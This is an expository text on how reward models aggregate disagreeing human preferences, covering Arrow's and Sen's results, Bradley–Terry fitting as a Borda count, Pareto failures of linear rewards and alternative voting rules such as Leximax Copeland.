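To look for people whom an average vector harms, Wojtowicz and colleagues fitted 15-feature vectors to the choices of 2,387 people in Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences over language-model responses. They then computed how each person would fare under the model that maximised total welfare. Welfare varied widely, and some people would have been better off if the model had chosen between responses at random.

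### How long should each vector be?

Lengthening one person's vector can reverse the sign of the total score, as it did when we multiplied Ana's by ten. Even a small change in length can be enough. For the difference (1, −0.5), Ana's score is 1, Ben's is −0.5 and Cal's is −1.1. The total is −0.6, which counts against the change. Doubling Ana's vector alters none of her choices, but it raises the total to 0.4, which counts in favor of the change.

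If we scale every vector to length one, the result depends on the units we use for the features. If we measure detail in units a third as large, the same two responses differ by (3, −0.5), and everyone's weight per unit of detail falls to a third. Rescaling the vectors to length one then gives (1, 0) for Ana, (0, 1) for Ben and about (−0.41, 0.91) for Cal. Their scores for the change are 3, −0.5 and −1.68, so the sum is now 0.82 instead of −0.6, even though the responses and everyone's preferences are the same. In the original units, the rescaling has tripled Ana's vector and lengthened Cal's by about half, while leaving Ben's alone. The internal features of a language model have no natural units, so a developer who scales vectors to length one is choosing whose preferences count for more.

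Bradley–Terry fitting gives each person's vector a length. As with the Moral Machine voters, that length reflects how consistently the person chooses, not how much is at stake for them.

The lengths matter less when people's vectors point in similar directions. If two people's vectors are 10° apart, doubling one turns their sum by less than 2°. Doubling Ana's vector turns the sum of hers and Ben's by 18°, and the sum of hers and Cal's by 45°. In the four datasets that Wojtowicz and colleagues studied, people's fitted vectors differed mostly in length for kidney allocation and food donations, but mostly in direction for the Moral Machine and Community Alignment. A developer can therefore worry less about lengths in the first two settings than when training a chatbot, which is the more common use.

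### Can we avoid comparing people?

Judging that one person's gain is larger than another's loss is an interpersonal comparison. The economist Kenneth Arrow thought such comparisons had no place in the theory of collective choice, and asked what we could do with rankings alone. He required a rule that turns every possible set of individual rankings into a complete and transitive collective ranking. The rule also had to satisfy the Pareto principle and independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the collective ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A and B. Arrow proved in 1951 that, with at least three options, only a dictatorship, in which one person's strict preferences always prevail, meets all these requirements.

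Arrow's theorem holds even when everyone has linear preferences, as long as there are at least two features. With one feature it fails, because everyone wants either more of it or less, so majority votes cannot form a cycle. With two or more, linear preferences still rule out many rankings, but preference vectors can produce all six rankings of any three responses that don't lie on a line. People can therefore disagree about those three responses in every way that Arrow's proof requires, so one person must be a dictator over them. Two such sets of three that share a pair must have the same dictator, because two people can't both always get their way on that pair. Moving between overlapping sets shows that the same person is a dictator over all the responses.

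In *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, Brandl and Brandt (2017) compare several results of this kind that economists have proved for lotteries. Philippe Mongin's version is the closest to people's linear scores, because it covers any convex set of options in a vector space. Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler's theorem needs at least four options and requires collective as well as individual preferences to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, much as we require the aggregate to be a vector. Brandl and Brandt escape the impossibility by letting collective preferences be intransitive. Their rule follows majority votes between options that involve no chance, so it can produce a cycle, which no single vector can reproduce.

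The average vector avoids Arrow's conclusion by violating independence of irrelevant alternatives, even if all vectors have length one. The sum of the three users' vectors gives the difference (1, −0.1) a score of 0.04, so the change is accepted. If Ana's vector becomes (0.8, 0.6), she still favours the change, and Ben and Cal still oppose it, but the score falls to −0.22 and the change is rejected. Ana now cares less about detail relative to caution, which affects the average even though her choice on this pair is the same.

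There is a good case for considering how much each person gains or loses, as well as which option they prefer. Peitler and Schlag retell David Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Four of them prefer option x, which gives them 1,001 toys each, to option y, which gives them 1,000. The fifth has a fatal illness that y would cure. The rankings alone favour x by four votes to one, but y is better because it would save the fifth child's life, while the others would each get only one toy fewer.

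Amartya Sen made this precise by starting from people's utilities instead of their rankings, and asking which changes to the utilities should leave the collective ranking unchanged. If we can make very few comparisons of utility, many changes must leave the ranking unchanged, and few rules meet that requirement. The table assumes that the rule also satisfies the Pareto principle and independence, which Sen applied to utilities instead of rankings.

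| What we can compare | Changes that must make no difference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only each person's own ranking | Any increasing transformation, different for each person | Dictatorship |
| Each person's own gains and losses | uᵢ becomes aᵢuᵢ + bᵢ, with aᵢ > 0 | Dictatorship |
| Gains and losses between people | uᵢ becomes auᵢ + bᵢ, with the same a > 0 for everyone | The total is available |
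| Levels of welfare between people | The same increasing transformation for everyone | The lowest score is available |

The second row may be surprising, because utilities contain more information than rankings. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, attribute this result to Sen. Ana's scores for A and B are 1 and 0, but we could turn them into 100 and 3 by multiplying by 97 and adding 3. If such changes make no difference, and the collective ranking of A and B can't depend on other responses, then it can depend only on which of the two each person scores higher. This is the same information that rankings contain, so Arrow's theorem applies.

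For linear scores, the multipliers aᵢ are the lengths of people's vectors. If we refuse to compare lengths, the second row applies and we cannot justify an average. To use the total, we need to know the vectors' relative lengths, but not anyone's absolute level of welfare. We would need those levels to apply a rule that protects the worst-off person.

Blackorby and Bossert think the most promising way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use richer information, including comparisons of utility between people. Sen's framework shows what we could do with comparable utilities, but not how a developer could obtain them. Harsanyi thought we make these comparisons by imagining ourselves in someone else's position, with that person's tastes. We do this in everyday life, but it is hard to see how to do it reliably for thousands of anonymous annotators.

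### Scaling by best and worst

A developer who can't measure the intensity of people's preferences can adopt a convention for comparing them. The best-known one is relative utilitarianism, which gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1, then adds up the scores. Changing the units we use to measure detail doesn't affect the result, because everyone's scores for the responses stay the same. We still get a single aggregate vector, because we only divide each person's vector by the gap between their best and worst original scores before adding.

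For A, B and C, the gaps are 1 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 1.4 for Cal. After rescaling, A gets a total of 1, B gets 2 and C gets 1.93, so B wins. If the developer then adds a response E = (0.5, −1), it explains a fair amount but tells the user to ignore the warnings on the packet. Nobody prefers E to C, and Ben and Cal both think E is the worst response. Ben's gap grows to 2 and Cal's to 1.6, so their preferences between the other responses count for less. B still gets 2, but C now gets 2.08 and wins, even though the only change was to add a response that nobody would choose.

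Peitler and Schlag argue that the context should sometimes matter, and show exactly how much influence it must have. They require the collective preferences to meet the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, treat everyone alike, and favour any option that some people prefer and nobody opposes. No rule can satisfy all of this together with both of two further requirements:

- **Independence.** The ranking of the available options doesn't depend on preferences about unavailable ones.
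- **Menu independence.** Removing an option doesn't change the ranking of those that remain.

Suppose we keep independence but apply menu independence only when each person is indifferent between the removed option and some lottery over the remaining ones. The only rule left is relative utilitarianism, with each person's scores scaled to the available options. Removing E may change the result, because Ben likes E less than any lottery over A, B and C. If we instead keep menu independence and weaken independence in a similar way, we have to scale each person's scores to all possible options, available or not. Both proofs need at least 2n + 4 possible options for n people, which is no obstacle for a language model.

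For a chatbot, scaling to the available options means a person's influence can change from one prompt to the next, so no single vector works for all prompts. Scaling to every possible response fixes each person's influence, but makes it depend on the worst thing the model could write. A person horrified by some bizarre response would then have less say about ordinary ones.

The convention can also reverse a policy decision. In one of Peitler and Schlag's examples, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35 if it may set separate prices, and otherwise charges everyone $30. The single price reduces students' consumer surplus, the value they get beyond what they pay, from $10,000 to $2,500, but raises adults' surplus from $61,250 to $80,000, so the total in dollars is higher. As a share of the most each group could gain, however, students' surplus falls from 0.25 to 0.06, while adults'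 surplus rises only from 0.25 to 0.33. If the groups are equally large, relative utilitarianism therefore favours separate prices.

This seems reasonable if a dollar matters more to a student, but the rule contains no information about that. It gives everyone the same range between best and worst, however much their stakes differ. Suppose Ana merely finds warnings tedious, while Ben takes a blood thinner that reacts badly with one of the painkillers. Relative utilitarianism treats the gap between the best and worst responses as equally large for both of them. We might still prefer it as a fair way of sharing influence, like one vote per person, but then we are no longer maximising total welfare.

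### Do the scores measure welfare?

Even if we agreed on the lengths, the sum might not measure total welfare. Sen raised this objection to Harsanyi's theorem, and John Weymark developed it in a 1991 essay on their debate. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes which lotteries a person would choose, but the person's welfare might be some other increasing function of that utility, such as its square root. On this view, Harsanyi proved that we can write the collective preferences as a weighted sum of people's utilities, but not that they maximise the sum of people's welfare.

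Suppose only Ana and Ben use the assistant, which can either give a response M = (0.5, 0.5) or toss a coin to choose between A and B. Each scores M at 0.5 and expects 0.5 from the coin toss, so both are indifferent. If welfare is the square root of the score, M gives each about 0.71, for a total of about 1.41. The coin toss always gives one of them 1 and the other 0, for a total of 1. A planner who maximises expected total welfare therefore prefers M, although neither Ana nor Ben does. This violates Pareto indifference, so Harsanyi's theorem does not apply.

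Harsanyi proposed measuring how much people want things by the risks they will take to get them. If someone would choose a 50/50 gamble between their best and worst outcomes over a guaranteed outcome in between, we can infer how they value the three relative to one another. But people may also simply dislike risk, so two people who would benefit equally from an outcome might accept different gambles to get it.

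Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin offered a different reply in 2016. They consider someone who believes we should rank definite outcomes by total welfare and also accepts Harsanyi's conditions for lotteries. Total welfare and the weighted sum of people's utilities must therefore rank definite outcomes in the same way. If people's utilities can vary independently, this is possible only if each person's welfare is a straight-line function of their utility. Someone with both views therefore cannot also believe, for example, that welfare is the square root of utility.

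This reply seems to work against a utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's conditions, but it gives other people no reason to become utilitarians. A utilitarian could also reject Pareto indifference, as the planner who prefers M does. With linear scores, people's utilities can't vary independently if there are more people than features. For example, Ana's and Cal's scores determine Ben's, so the argument doesn't directly apply to the three of them.

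The geometric result still holds whatever people's scores mean, so an aggregate vector that respects unanimity must be a nonnegative combination of their vectors. The objection applies to the claim that a particular combination makes people as well off as possible. To support that claim, a developer would need evidence about people's attitudes to risk or about their welfare. Ordinary preference data contain neither, because annotators only choose between two definite responses.

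## What does ordinary reward training do with disagreement?

When people disagree, Bradley–Terry fitting acts as a voting rule. If each response can have any reward, the rule is Borda count, which sometimes goes against the majority. If all the rewards must come from one preference vector, the fit can even contradict a preference that everyone shares.

### Why the fit is a Borda count

Suppose a developer has unlimited data on a fixed set of responses, and annotators compare every pair equally often. Let p(x, y) be the share of choices that favour x over y, and set p(x, x) to 1/2. Each response x gets its own reward r(x), which doesn't depend on any features. Training minimises

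L = −Σ p(x, y) log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair. We can find out how the fitted rewards rank the responses in three steps:

1. A small increase in r(x) changes the loss at the rate Σ [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x, y)], summed over all y.
2. At the minimum this rate is zero, so Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)). The left side adds up how often x actually wins, and the right side adds up how often the fitted rewards predict it will win.
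3. Let f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(y)). This is the same function for every response, and it increases with t. Each response's total wins equal f(r(x)), so a response with more wins has a higher reward.

Total wins are the Borda count, up to a constant and a change of scale, so the rewards rank responses by Borda count.

In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) trace the equation in step 2 to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments. Bradley and Terry found it independently in 1952, as did Lester Ford in 1957. They all assumed that every competitor has one true strength, which makes ranking by wins uncontroversial. A 2009 paper by Lowell Anderson and colleagues came closest to the modern statement. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) applied the result to RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning*. They treat the annotator's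 identity as "hidden context", which affects the choices but which the reward model can't take into account.

### A response that wins every vote but loses

Suppose three people rank three responses X, Y, Z, and two people rank them Y, Z, X. X beats Y by three votes to two and beats Z by the same margin, so it wins both of its majority contests. The Borda count gives a response one point each time a person ranks another response below it. X gets 6 points, Y gets 7 and Z gets 2, so Y wins.

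The fitted rewards are 0 for X, 0.31 for Y and −1.24 for Z. Here is how their predictions compare with people's choices:

| Choice | Actual share | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|
| X over Y | 60% | 42% |
| X over Z | 60% | 78% |
| Y over Z | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but each response's total is right. For example, X's two shares add up to 120% in both columns. Because Y beats Z so decisively, the model wrongly predicts that Y also beats X. Without Z, which nobody ranks first, X would have a higher reward than Y.

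People can also exploit this. If X's three supporters pretend to rank Y last, X still has 6 points, but Y falls to 4 and Z rises only to 5, so X wins. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences.

### Borda count and total welfare

Borda count can also differ from the total score. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine an assistant that helps students apply to college and asks them whether they like answers that mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most users have wealthy parents and would rather read about something else. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers the score by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%. The average gain is 3.2 points, but a reward model trained on their votes would give higher scores to answers that leave the grant out.

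This happens even if users choose with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so that people with stronger preferences choose more consistently. Only 42% of choices then favour mentioning the grant, because the probability that a student chooses the response mentioning it can't exceed 100%, however badly they need the grant. MaxMin-RLHF, which trains for the worst-off group, is one attempt to protect such minorities.

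A response's Borda count is the average, across people, of its percentile in each person's own scores, so very high and very low scores have less influence than they would in a total. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on artificial responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, everyone's score for a response was its number. From 0.8 upwards, the score was twice the number half the time and zero otherwise, so the average score was still the number. The average score is highest at 1, but the Borda count rises to 0.9 just below 0.8 and then drops to 0.45. The rewards they fitted followed the Borda count closely.

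Whether this is a fault depends on the case. A rule that discounts extreme scores will fail the low-income students, but it also prevents a few people with extreme preferences from deciding the outcome. Halpern and colleagues say Borda count favours compromises that no group strongly objects to, and note the standard complaint that it rewards blandness.

Borda count and average score sometimes rank responses the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that they do if people's scores vary around the average independently and in the same way for every response, under a mild condition that normal and uniform distributions meet. The assumption of equal variation seems plausible for small differences in taste, but much less so for the Pell Grant, where opinions about one answer vary far more than opinions about most others.

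### What if developers take a majority vote first?

If several annotators judge each pair, a developer can keep only the majority's choice. Every p(x, y) then becomes 0 or 1, and a response's total wins become the number of majority contests it wins. Ranking responses by that number is the Copeland rule. In the example, X wins two contests, Y one and Z none, so X now has the highest reward.

There is a technical complication. If the majorities don't form a cycle, the developer can always reduce the loss by making the gaps between rewards larger, so no finite rewards are best. The usual remedy is to add a penalty of (λ/2) Σ r(x)², where λ is a small positive number. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, show how this affects the equation for total wins. In terms of sums, it becomes

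Σ p(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)) + λ r(x).

The right side still increases with r(x), so the ranking by wins is unchanged.

Majority labels also discard the size of each majority. The annotators prefer Y to Z unanimously and X to Y by only three to two, but the two preferences look the same after the vote. The method also needs more than one judgement per pair. With only one, there is no majority to take, and the fit approximates Borda count again.

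### Whose judgements do laboratories use?

According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent deployments take majority votes and treat the remaining disagreement as noise. They cite work including OpenAI's 2020 paper on summarising text and Anthropic's 2022 paper on Constitutional AI. These examples are early, so they are weak evidence about how laboratories train models in 2026.

Annotators may also disagree because the laboratory gave them different instructions. For a dataset that Anthropic published in 2022, some annotators chose the more helpful and honest response, while others chose the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each half of the data and on both halves together, then tested the models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model give a harmful answer. For each jailbreak, the reward models scored one safe response and one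 harmful response.

| Training data | Scored the harmful response higher | Agreed with people about helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The model trained on harmlessness was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. The combined model judged helpfulness nearly as well as the one trained on it, but preferred the harmful response for a quarter of the jailbreak prompts. The researchers attribute this to Borda count, under which a harmful answer can score well by winning many comparisons on helpfulness. That fits the results, but most ways of mixing the two halves of the data would probably also produce a model between the other two. The developer also knew which instruction each annotator had followed, and so could have trained two reward models and decided explicitly how to combine them.

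Constitutional AI makes the instructions more explicit by using a written list of principles to guide the comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* treats each principle as a voter, so the same mathematics describes conflicts between principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A written list doesn't remove disagreement between people, because someone still has to choose the principles and decide what to do when they conflict.

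### How one vector can overrule everyone

If each response's reward can be set independently, the fitted reward is always higher for A than for B when everyone prefers A to B. Anyone who prefers B to a third response also prefers A to it, so A wins at least as often as B against every other response. A also beats B, so it has the higher Borda count.

This guarantee no longer holds when the rewards must come from one preference vector. In the paper on axioms, Ge and colleagues consider any training method that minimises a sum of losses ℓ(z), where z is the rejected response's reward minus the chosen one's. They assume that ℓ is lower at some z than at zero, and that it is either strictly convex, or convex and never decreasing. Bradley–Terry fitting and several other common methods meet these conditions. They prove in Theorem 3.1 that every such method can violate both the Pareto principle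 and pairwise majority consistency, even if everyone has linear preferences and the developer knows everyone's full ranking.

The proof uses three responses, a = (2, 1), b = (1, 1) and c = (0, 0), and a near-copy of each. The copies are a′ = (2 − ε, 1), b′ = (1 − ε, 1) and c′ = (−ε, δε), where ε is small and δ is between 0 and 1. For example, suppose ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, and the features are again detail and caution. Two people have the vector (1, 4), so they care mostly about caution. A third has (−1, 0), so they dislike detail and are indifferent to caution. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model to their rankings gives a vector of about (0.42, 0.09).

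| Response | Score for each of the two | Score for the third | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = (2, 1) | 6 | −2 | 0.93 |
| a′ = (1.9, 1) | 5.9 | −1.9 | 0.89 |
| b = (1, 1) | 5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| b′ = (0.9, 1) | 4.9 | −0.9 | 0.47 |
| c′ = (−0.1, 0.05) | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |
| c = (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three people prefer c′ to c, but the fitted reward ranks c higher, which violates the Pareto principle. The fitted reward also violates pairwise majority consistency, because two of the three people share a vector, and that vector produces the majority ranking.

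The published proof gives the larger group the wrong vector, (1, 1). Under this vector, c′ scores −ε + δε, which is negative, so the group would prefer c. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes this error and that the theorem holds once the vector is corrected. The vector (1, 2/δ) works because c′ then scores −ε + 2ε = ε, which is positive. With δ = 0.5, this is the vector (1, 4) in the table.

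A simpler example is enough to violate pairwise majority consistency. If X, Y and Z have two features and don't lie on a line, a preference vector can produce any gaps between their rewards. A linear fit therefore ranks them Y, X, Z, as the unrestricted fit does, even though the majority ranking X, Y, Z is realizable. This failure comes from Borda count, whereas the Pareto failure comes from forcing all the rewards to share one vector.

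### Why the fit gives up the unanimous pair

The first calculation leaves out the copies. Two of the three people prefer a to b, b to c, and a to c. Since every comparison splits the same way, the best fit puts b's reward halfway between the other two. Going from c to b adds one unit of detail and one of caution, while going from b to a adds only one unit of detail. These steps can add equal reward only if caution has zero weight. The fitted vector is about (0.47, 0), even though two of the three people care four times as much about caution as about detail.

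When we add the copies, the unanimous preference for c′ shifts the vector towards caution, but not enough to rank c′ above c. That would require the weight on caution to be more than twice the weight on detail, which would make the fit worse on the other fourteen pairs, all of which split two to one. Ranking c′ below c adds little to the loss because the two responses are so similar. The fitted reward adds 0.71 to the loss for each vote on this pair, compared with 0.69 if the two responses had equal rewards.

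If everyone agreed on everything, training could keep lengthening the vector until even tiny differences between responses produced large gaps in reward. Disagreement prevents this because a longer vector increases the loss on disputed pairs. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* compares this limit to a budget, most of which goes to comparisons that are common or involve large feature differences.

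The same paper shows that fixing the length of the fitted vector can cause the problem even with only one person. Suppose a person with the vector (0.5, 1) compares each pair of (1, 0), (0, 0) and (−0.1, 0.1), and the fitted vector must have length one. The person's vector is 63° from the first feature's axis, but the fitted vector is about 3° from it, because the options in two of the three comparisons differ mostly in the first feature. The fitted vector ranks (0, 0) above (−0.1, 0.1), although the person prefers (−0.1, 0.1).

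A more flexible reward doesn't rule out the failure. For polynomial rewards of degree k, the paper constructs a violation with three people and k(k + 1) + 2 responses, which is 4 responses for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. It also proves a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and a suitable limit on the size of their weights.

These results show that violations are possible, but not that they are common. In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, which tested real rankings of AI-written statements, a linear reward fitted with Bradley–Terry on all 768 features contradicted 2.2% of unanimous preferences, while the paper's own method contradicted 0.4%. With only 150 features, Bradley–Terry contradicted 8.3% and the paper's method 9.3%, so most of those violations probably came from having too few features, not from Bradley–Terry fitting.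 The researchers limited each weight to between −1 and 1 and stopped the Bradley–Terry training after at most 100 steps, so longer training without the weight limit might have done better.

Many annotators rarely agree unanimously, except when one response is plainly bad. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* argues that the Pareto principle matters more when the voters are a few written principles. For example, a violation could then give a higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic than another.

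### Paraphrases change the result

Borda count depends on which other responses are in the dataset. In the example with X, Y and Z, both groups rank Z directly below Y, so Z could be a slightly worse paraphrase of Y. If the developer had collected only X and Y, X would have won. Adding Z puts Y ahead because Y always beats Z.

Adding near-copies of a response can change which response wins, even when people have no preference between the copies. Suppose we add three paraphrases of X to the original three responses, and people choose at random between X and its paraphrases. Against each paraphrase, X gets 2.5 points on average and Y gets 2. X's total rises from 6 to 13.5 and Y's from 7 to 13, so X now wins even though nobody's preferences among the original responses have changed.

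This is a practical problem because language models usually write the responses that annotators compare, and they tend to give the same few answers in many wordings. As Halpern and colleagues point out, the number of versions of an answer in the dataset then depends on how the developer sampled and filtered the responses. Removing exact copies is easy, but near-copies are harder to find.

Procaccia and colleagues define a requirement for avoiding the problem. If a new response is similar enough to an existing one, the two should get nearly the same reward, and the rewards of all existing responses should barely change. They prove that standard reward training does not meet this requirement.

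Their alternative gives less weight to responses that closely resemble many others. They tested it on answers to a single prompt, with language models as the annotators. Adding near-copies changed the standard rewards much more than the weighted ones. The developer still has to choose how to measure similarity. A measure based on wording might treat "take both" and "don't take both" as near-copies.

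### Small gaps in reward can become large

When developers train the language model on these rewards, β sets the cost of moving away from its original behaviour. If the training fully succeeds, the new probability of each response is proportional to

original probability × e^(reward / β).

The smaller β is, the more a gap in reward matters. Y's reward is only 0.31 higher than X's, and if the original model writes X, Y and Z equally often, the trained model's probabilities are:

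| β | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 51% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 95% | almost 0% |

When β is 0.1, the model almost always writes Y, even though 60% of people prefer X. Halpern and colleagues connect this to preference collapse, in which a model concentrates on a few high-reward responses.

The same can happen with a unanimous preference. In the six-response example, the misranked pair has the lowest rewards, so a strongly trained model would rarely write either response. Suppose we instead shift a′ to (2 − ε, 1 + δε), so that everyone prefers it to a. If ε is small enough, the fitted vector still ranks a first, and with a small enough β, the model writes a almost every time.

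A larger β reduces this effect, but it also stops the model from learning what people agree on. With β at 1, the model still writes Z 11% of the time, even though all five people prefer Y to Z.

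## Which voting rules can return a single vector?

Some voting rules, such as the Copeland rule, never contradict a unanimous preference and always follow the majority preferences when these form a ranking. But a developer who needs a single preference vector can't always use such a rule, because there may be no vector that produces its ranking. Researchers have tried to get around this by changing the rule, the comparisons and the reward.

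### A majority ranking that no vector produces

Micha, in *Towards Pluralistic Alignment*, illustrates the problem with five responses that have three features each. Suppose three people with the vectors (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2.5, 1, 3) score them:

| | S = (20, 0, 0) | T = (0, 20, 0) | U = (0, 10, 10) | V = (0, 0, 1) | W = (1, 0, 0) | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 60 | 40 | 30 | 1 | 3 | S, T, U, W, V |
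| (1, 3, 2) | 20 | 60 | 50 | 2 | 1 | T, U, S, V, W |
| (2.5, 1, 3) | 50 | 20 | 40 | 3 | 2.5 | S, U, T, V, W |

The majorities rank the responses S, T, U, V, W without a cycle, and both the Copeland rule and Borda count return this ranking. To put S above T, a vector must give the first feature more weight than the second. To put T above U, it must give the second more weight than the third, and to put V above W, it must give the third more weight than the first. These requirements on the weights form a cycle, so no vector can produce this ranking.

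Pairwise majority consistency therefore imposes no requirement in this case. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) encounters the same difficulty with Borda count and a proportional voting rule. To compare them with linear rules, it computes an "effective direction" for each batch of options, using the number of pairs on which two rankings differ. That direction can change from batch to batch, so it doesn't give the developer a single vector for all batches.

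A linear program like the one for the feasibility region can check whether a ranking is realizable. In the paper on axioms, Ge and colleagues look for a vector v with

v · x ≥ v · y + 1

for each response x and the response y directly below it. The 1 rules out ties. It excludes no realizable ranking, because we can always lengthen a vector until the gaps are large enough.

### Following majorities is not enough

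As we saw, developers can keep only the majority's choice on each pair. Ge and colleagues fit a linear reward to these majority verdicts by minimising

L = Σ ℓ(r(y) − r(x)), summed over all pairs where a majority prefers x to y.

They prove that this guarantees pairwise majority consistency if ℓ never decreases and falls below ℓ(0) somewhere. If some vector produces the majority ranking, lengthening it moves the loss on every pair towards its minimum. A vector that reverses even one majority has a loss of at least ℓ(0) on that pair. For the Bradley–Terry loss, ℓ(0) is 0.69 and the minimum is zero. In the six-response example where ordinary training reversed a unanimous preference, training with the new loss returns the majority ranking, which puts c′ above c.

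This loss can still violate the Pareto principle when the majority ranking isn't realizable. No linear rule that uses only majority verdicts can guarantee the principle. The proof uses nine responses, four features and five people. Eight responses have one feature at 1 or −1 and the other three at 0. The ninth, M, has all four features at 1/5, and a majority prefers it to each of the other eight.

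No vector can rank M first. M's score is a fifth of the sum of the four weights, so it is at most four-fifths of the largest weight, ignoring signs. One of the other eight responses scores exactly that largest weight. Whatever vector the rule returns, it therefore puts some response above M. For each response that could end up there, Ge and colleagues construct five people's rankings that produce the same majority verdicts, but in which all five people prefer M to that response. The rule can't tell these cases apart, so it returns the same vector in all of them and contradicts a unanimous preference in at least one. (The paper describes the majorities in this example as forming a ranking, but four of the responses form a cycle. The proof works anyway.)

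### Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto

A rule that also knows which preferences are unanimous can do better. Ge and colleagues call theirs Leximax Copeland subject to Pareto. It works as follows:

1. Count how many majority contests each response wins, and list every pair on which everyone agrees.
2. Go through the responses in order of wins. For each one, use a linear program to check whether some vector ranks it first and respects every unanimous preference. Give first place to the first response that passes.
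3. Keep that place fixed and fill the next one in the same way, until every response has a place.

For m responses, this takes at most m(m + 1)/2 linear programs. Let's run it on the painkiller responses. B wins two contests, C wins one and A wins none, and there are no unanimous preferences. To rank B first, a vector (v₁, v₂) must satisfy

−v₁ + v₂ ≥ 1 and −0.5v₁ + 0.2v₂ ≥ 1.

The vector (0, 5), which is five times Ben's vector, satisfies both. Putting C second adds the constraint −0.5v₁ + 0.8v₂ ≥ 1, which (0, 5) also satisfies. A comes last, so the rule returns B, C, A.

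The tests change the ranking of Micha's five responses. S, T and U take the first three places, which requires more weight on the first feature than on the third. V has the next most wins, but with that weighting it can't rank above W. The rule therefore returns S, T, U, W, V, even though two people prefer V to W. Because the rule fills places from the top, the majority preferences it violates tend to be near the bottom. That is probably the right priority for a language model, which will rarely write low-ranked responses.

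The rule satisfies both the Pareto principle and pairwise majority consistency. It can always find a ranking, because each person's own ranking is realizable by assumption and respects every unanimous preference. If the majority ranking is realizable, it meets all of the rule's conditions, so the rule returns it. Any response that a majority ranks first comes first, and a winner can't lose by moving up in somebody's ranking. However, the rule can return the same ranking for two separate groups and a different one for the two groups combined.

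The rule depends on people having linear preferences. Suppose the only features are detail and warnings, and everyone wants warnings only in detailed answers. No vector can express that preference, and *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* notes that the rule then can't fill even the first place in the ranking.

Real datasets rarely contain full rankings, but the rule needs only the majority preference on each pair and the pairs on which everyone agrees. Ge and colleagues suggest estimating these from a sample. This should work well for clear majorities, but unanimity is harder to establish because a sample can easily miss the one person who disagrees.

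Even with perfect data, the rule doesn't determine which vector to use, because any vector between 68° and 212° produces the ranking B, C, A. That range includes Ben's and Cal's vectors, which rank other responses differently, and some vectors that penalise caution, which none of the three users does. The guarantees cover only the responses that people compared, so they don't help the developer choose among these vectors.

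The rule also ignores how strongly people feel. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik, 2025) studies how much total welfare a voting rule can lose in the worst case because it uses only rankings. When people's scores are linear, the paper's bounds on this loss depend on the number of features, not on the number of voters or options.

### Why fewest disagreements can overrule everyone

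The Kemeny rule returns the ranking that contradicts the fewest pairwise preferences across all people. We can adapt it by restricting it to realizable rankings. Ge and colleagues show that this linear version still satisfies pairwise majority consistency but no longer satisfies the Pareto principle.

Their example has six people and seven features. All six give feature 1 more weight than feature 2. Five give feature 2 more weight than feature 3, five give feature 3 more than feature 4, and so on, until five give feature 7 more than feature 1. A different person disagrees each time. No vector can satisfy all seven inequalities, so any vector the rule returns must violate at least one.

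Only one pair of responses depends on the unanimous inequality, while three pairs depend on each of the others. Breaking the unanimous inequality adds six disagreements. Breaking any of the others adds 15 and removes three, for a net increase of 12. The linear Kemeny rule therefore reverses the preference that everyone shares.

The linear version has one advantage over Leximax Copeland. If it returns the same ranking for two separate groups, it also returns that ranking for the combined group. Requiring the linear version to respect unanimous preferences would restore the Pareto principle but remove this advantage.

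### Changing the comparisons instead of the rule

Developers already have software for minimising a loss, so they might prefer to keep it and change something else. As we saw, more flexible rewards such as polynomials don't solve the problem. So in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy also try keeping the reward linear and changing the data.

Bradley–Terry fitting and many similar methods satisfy the Pareto principle if the differences between compared responses all have the same length and point equally often in every direction, and at least two people's vectors point in different directions. This holds even for pairs of responses that nobody has compared.

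We can see why from the symmetry of the data. No direction is special, so for a fitted vector v of a given length, each person's contribution to the loss depends only on the angle between v and that person's vector. The smaller the angle, the lower the loss. Now suppose everyone likes a change x of length one, but v · x is negative. Replace v with

v − 2(v · x)x.

This is the mirror image of v, so it has the same length. We have added a positive multiple of x, which everyone likes, so it makes a smaller angle with every person's vector than v does. It therefore has a lower loss, so v can't have been the best fit.

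Pairwise majority consistency still fails. With two Bens and one Ana, the majority's preferences on every possible pair match only Ben's vector, but the fitted vector moves partway towards Ana's. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that the requirement is desirable here, since it would make the result jump from one vector to another as a group grew from 49% to 51%. Their doubt seems right, especially if the developer wants minorities to have some influence.

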